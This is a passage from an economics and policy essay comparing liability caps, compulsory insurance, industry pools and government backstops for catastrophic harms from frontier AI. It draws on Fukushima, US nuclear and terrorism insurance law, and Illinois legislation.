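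Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 meters could reach the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the company put off building defenses. One accident doesn't prove that a cap on liability would have worked as well, but Shavell's model predicts too little care from a company that owns a tenth of what it might destroy. TEPCO's managers may also have guessed that the government would not let Tokyo's power company fail. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, far more than they had, and an appeals court overturned the order in 2025.

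Japan therefore had a backstop all along, but had not explained how it would work or charged operators enough for it. Trout argues more generally that a government can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry collapse, so it bears the risk whether or not this is written into law.

The accident also exposed a weakness in requiring an industry to pay for its members' disasters. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan was offline, and the companies that had to contribute were losing the income they needed to pay.

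### Who would pay under the AI proposals

The table applies several proposals to losses of $10 billion, $500 billion and $16 trillion. As in the running example, the developer has $100 billion. Other frontier developers can together pay an assumed $1 trillion. These figures and some of the limits explained below are illustrative.

| Arrangement | $10 billion loss | $500 billion loss | $16 trillion loss |
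|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | Developer pays it all | Developer $100 billion, victims $400 billion | Developer $100 billion, victims $15.9 trillion |
| Friedman's shared liability | Developer pays it all | Developer $100 billion, other developers $400 billion | Developer $100 billion, other developers $1 trillion, victims $14.9 trillion |
| Trout's compulsory insurance and state indemnity | Insurers pay it all | Insurers $20 billion, developer $100 billion, government $380 billion | Insurers $20 billion, developer $100 billion, government $15.88 trillion |
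| Terrorism-style backstop | Insurers pay it all | Insurers $28 billion, government $72 billion, developer $100 billion, victims $300 billion | Insurers $28 billion, government $72 billion, developer $100 billion, victims $15.8 trillion |
| Nuclear-style layers | Insurers $0.5 billion, developers' pool $9.5 billion | Insurers $0.5 billion, pool $30 billion, government $469.5 billion | Insurers $0.5 billion, pool $30 billion, government $15.97 trillion |

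For a $10 billion loss, the schemes mainly change who pays, because this developer could afford the loss anyway. At $500 billion, they determine whether most victims get anything. At $16 trillion, all the private contributions combined would cover only a small share. Paying the rest would take roughly three years of federal revenue, which the government would have to raise from a population that had just suffered the disaster.

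#### Friedman's shared liability

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier developer can't pay all the damages it owes for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on the American system of guaranty associations, which pay the customers of failed insurers by charging the surviving insurers.

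In the $1 trillion disaster, the other developers would owe $900 billion. The $2 billion precaution would save the responsible developer only $0.5 billion a year, but it would save the others $4.5 billion, bringing the total to $5 billion, the full benefit to society. The other developers would therefore gain by helping to pay for the precaution or pressing the responsible developer to take it.

The other developers would have to agree on how to fund the precaution, because the developer needs another $1.5 billion a year before it is worth buying. If there are four other developers with equal shares, each saves $1.125 billion, so none would pay the $1.5 billion alone, and each would prefer that the other three pay. Friedman expects developers to sign safety agreements, share tools for controlling AI and perhaps form a mutual insurer. As competitors, they might need an antitrust exemption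 to do this without fear of being sued.

Friedman would divide the bill among developers by risk, using measures such as computing power, model size and revenue. These are easy to check, but they reflect a developer's size more than how careful it is. A developer that doubled its spending on containment would owe the same share as before. It would owe less if the formula also counted inspection results.

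Sharing the cost with competitors could create moral hazard. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible developer pay everything it has before the others owe anything. He also considers a lower threshold, since bankruptcy might push skilled staff and valuable models to less careful organizations. But a lower threshold would weaken the developer's incentive to take precautions. In the running example, if the others began paying once damages reached $20 billion, the developer would lose $20 billion in the disaster instead of $100 billion, and the precaution would be worth $100 million a year to it instead of $500 million. Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as loans, which would restore some of that incentive.

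The scheme's biggest weakness, which Japan encountered, is that a disaster could also weaken the companies that owe the $900 billion. If it persuaded governments to switch off one developer's models, they might switch off similar models elsewhere, and those companies would then lose their revenue and much of their market value.

#### Trout's cap and state indemnity

In 2024, Trout proposed copying several features of nuclear law. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. They would have to carry insurance, and their liability would be capped.

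Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, not the customer who deployed the agent or the company that hosted it. This would make better use of scarce insurance. If ten companies involved in one blackout each needed a $2 billion policy, insurers would have to commit $20 billion to a single event, while one policy for the developer would concentrate the cover where victims could claim it. But customers would have much less reason to supervise their agents. Trout replies that customers can do less to prevent harm as AI becomes more autonomous. That seems right when a model escapes its containment, but not when a customer gives an agent the password to a power station.

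Trout argues that a liability cap set well above developers' assets would not make them less careful, because bankruptcy already limits what they can lose. A cap of $200 billion, for example, would change nothing for the developer with $100 billion. Trout also argues that raising the cap far above $200 billion would mostly make developers do less, without making them more careful, because there is only so much useful safety work to buy. But $200 billion is ten times what Trout later thought private insurers could provide, so compulsory insurance could not fill the gap between the developer's assets and the cap.

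For uninsurable losses, Trout would use the government scheme mentioned earlier, in which developers pay a fee before each large training run, based on their risk and the computing power involved. Suppose the government promised to pay the $900 billion that the developer in the running example could not. A fair yearly fee would be $9 billion without the precaution and $4.5 billion with it. Like Weil's near-miss damages, that difference is enough to make the developer take the precaution, but the government wouldn't have to wait for a near miss. The developer would also have to withdraw the agent, because it earns only $3 billion a year, less than even the lower fee. That is the right result, because even with the precaution the agent would cause $5 billion a year of expected harm.

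The fee does need a credible estimate of the risk, and the people who know most about a model work for the company that would pay. Trout would survey independent experts and developers together, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Part of the reward for choosing an answer is

log(actual share who chose it / share that people predicted)

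If people predict that only 15 percent of experts will put a disaster's chance above 1 percent, and 30 percent do, the experts who gave that answer earn a reward because it was more common than predicted. Someone with private information tends to think that others share it more often than the group expects, so under the method's assumptions an honest answer earns the most when most others are honest. Trout would exclude a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, fine developers that colluded, and reward whistleblowers.

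The method rewards experts for honest estimates, which can still be wrong. If nearly all experts honestly underestimated the chance that an AI system would escape control, the fee would be too low and nobody would lose money for being wrong. Trout acknowledges that the mechanism needs more testing. Even so, a rough fee would probably be better than the one the government used to charge nuclear plants for its indemnity. That fee depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so operators got no discount for safety.

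The government would use some of the fees to match developers' spending on safety research. Under the matching formula, called quadratic financing, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five developers each gave $1 million to a containment project, it would receive $25 million, of which the government would provide $20 million. If one developer gave the full $5 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favors research that helps everyone, which each developer would otherwise leave for its competitors to fund.

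#### A terrorism-style backstop

Congress created a backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002, after insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to their business customers. If the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and total losses are large enough, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. The government then pays 80 percent of the insured losses above the deductibles, until total losses reach $100 billion a year. It charges nothing in advance, but can recover some of its spending later through a surcharge on policyholders.

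The table assumes that insurers' deductibles add up to $10 billion and that customers have bought enough cover to use the whole program. Insurers would then pay the first $10 billion and a fifth of the next $90 billion, or $28 billion in total. The developer's assets would go to victims whose losses the program did not cover.

The terrorism program reimburses insurers, so it does nothing for people without insurance. An AI version would have to forbid AI exclusions, or insurers would keep excluding the risk and there would be no claims to reimburse. It would also do little for deterrence, because it would lower insurers' losses without charging the developer whose model caused them. According to CSIS, the July 2026 AIUC report favors government involvement but describes the terrorism program as a subsidy in practice and cites evidence of moral hazard.

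The Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, such as one that makes several cloud-computing companies fail at once. This practice would be worth copying even without the backstop. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes the same exercise for AI catastrophes. It would be cheap, and the government would learn which losses insurers already face without knowing it.

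#### Nuclear-style layers

CSIS prefers a structure closer to Price-Anderson. The AIUC report suggests that private insurance should pay about the first $500 million of losses, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions (the table assumes $30 billion). The federal government would pay only for losses above that. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the law now but wait for better data on losses before committing money.

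### Whether to cap liability

Insurers are more willing to sell cover when a cap on liability lets them know the most they can lose. A cap can also help victims. After a catastrophic accident, they would collect more from a capped operator with $16 billion in guaranteed funds than from an operator with unlimited liability and $2 billion. The US Supreme Court relied partly on this reasoning in 1978 when it upheld the nuclear cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. Without a cap, a useful technology might also never reach the market, if its makers had to insure against the worst conceivable accident.

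The same cap shifts all losses above it from the company to victims or taxpayers. Unless the company pays for this protection, it receives a subsidy, which is largest for the most dangerous activities.

Economists have tried to estimate how large a subsidy nuclear plants receive from the cap on their liability. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the cap was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor under the rules adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. For 95 reactors, ignoring inflation, these estimates imply a total subsidy of between $57 million and $2.1 billion a year. They differ mainly because they use different assumptions about accidents so rare that nobody has good data on them.

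The range would be wider for AI. In the running example, a free guarantee for the $900 billion that the developer can't pay would be worth $9 billion a year if the annual chance of disaster was 1 percent, and $90 million if it was 1 in 10,000. Experts' estimates of that chance differ enough that both sides in the argument over caps could cite one in support.

The level of the cap matters more than the principle of having one. Nuclear operators in 1957 owned little compared with the damage they might do, so a cap near the amount insurers could pay weakened deterrence only slightly. Frontier developers own much more. Suppose five developers shared the AIUC report's layers equally and the law ended their liability there, as Price-Anderson does for reactor operators. In the $1 trillion disaster, the responsible developer would pay $6 billion toward the pool instead of losing its $100 billion.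 Even with a risk-based premium on the first $500 million, the precaution would save the developer only about $32.5 million a year, compared with $500 million without the cap. The law would therefore compensate some victims of a large disaster but make such a disaster more likely.

A fee for the government's guarantee would correct this. The government would be responsible for the $969.5 billion above the first $30.5 billion, and a fair fee would fall by about $4.8 billion a year if the developer took the precaution. If lawmakers can't agree on such a fee, they should follow Trout and set the cap well above what the developer owns, so that the developer loses its own money before taxpayers have to pay.

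### The Illinois liability shield

Illinois considered going further than a cap with Senate Bill 3444, an OpenAI-backed bill that would have shielded developers from liability for harms such as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish safety and transparency reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI argued that the bill focused on the most serious risks while allowing people and businesses to use the technology. Anthropic and the Secure AI Project, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, opposed it.

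Price-Anderson caps nuclear operators' liability after they provide about $16 billion for victims. SB 3444 would have given qualifying AI developers complete protection without requiring them to provide any money. It would also have distorted incentives, because a careless developer could owe the full amount if its agent did $900 million of property damage but nothing if the damage reached $50 billion.

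Illinois lawmakers instead passed SB 315, which requires outside firms to audit frontier developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) takes the opposite position to SB 3444, imposing strict liability on the grounds that frontier AI is an ultrahazardous activity. According to its findings, the harm could be too large for any single victim or business to absorb or insure.

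### When nobody is left to pay

In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan). If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to file a claim, hear it or pay it. Trout accepts that governments, too, are judgment-proof against such harms. Survivors of a disaster that destroyed the courts and the financial system would also go uncompensated, because they could not collect on an insurance policy or a government bond.

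A promise to pay after one of these disasters deters a developer no more than the prospect of losing its business already does. A fee charged beforehand can add to that deterrence, because the government collects it while the developer still has something to lose. The government can charge for the risk even if it couldn't pay for the disaster, in which case the fee is simply a tax on danger, as Trout describes it.

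The fee would be enormous unless the risk was tiny. American agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. For all 340 million Americans, that comes to about $4.4 quadrillion. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing them all would justify a fee of about $440 billion a year, far more than any frontier developer earns. At 1 in a million, the fee would be $4.4 billion, which the largest developers could pay. A government that charged a fee based on the higher estimate would in effect be banning the activity, and an explicit ban would be simpler.

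Regulators can also act on these risks directly. They can require outside tests before a developer trains or releases a model, order stronger containment, or refuse permission until the developer shows that its safeguards work. They need to know which precautions are effective, and with frontier AI they often don't. But a direct order doesn't depend on the developer's assets or on anyone's ability to pay after a disaster. It also applies to managers who are sure the disaster won't happen and would pay almost any fee to train the next model before their competitors.
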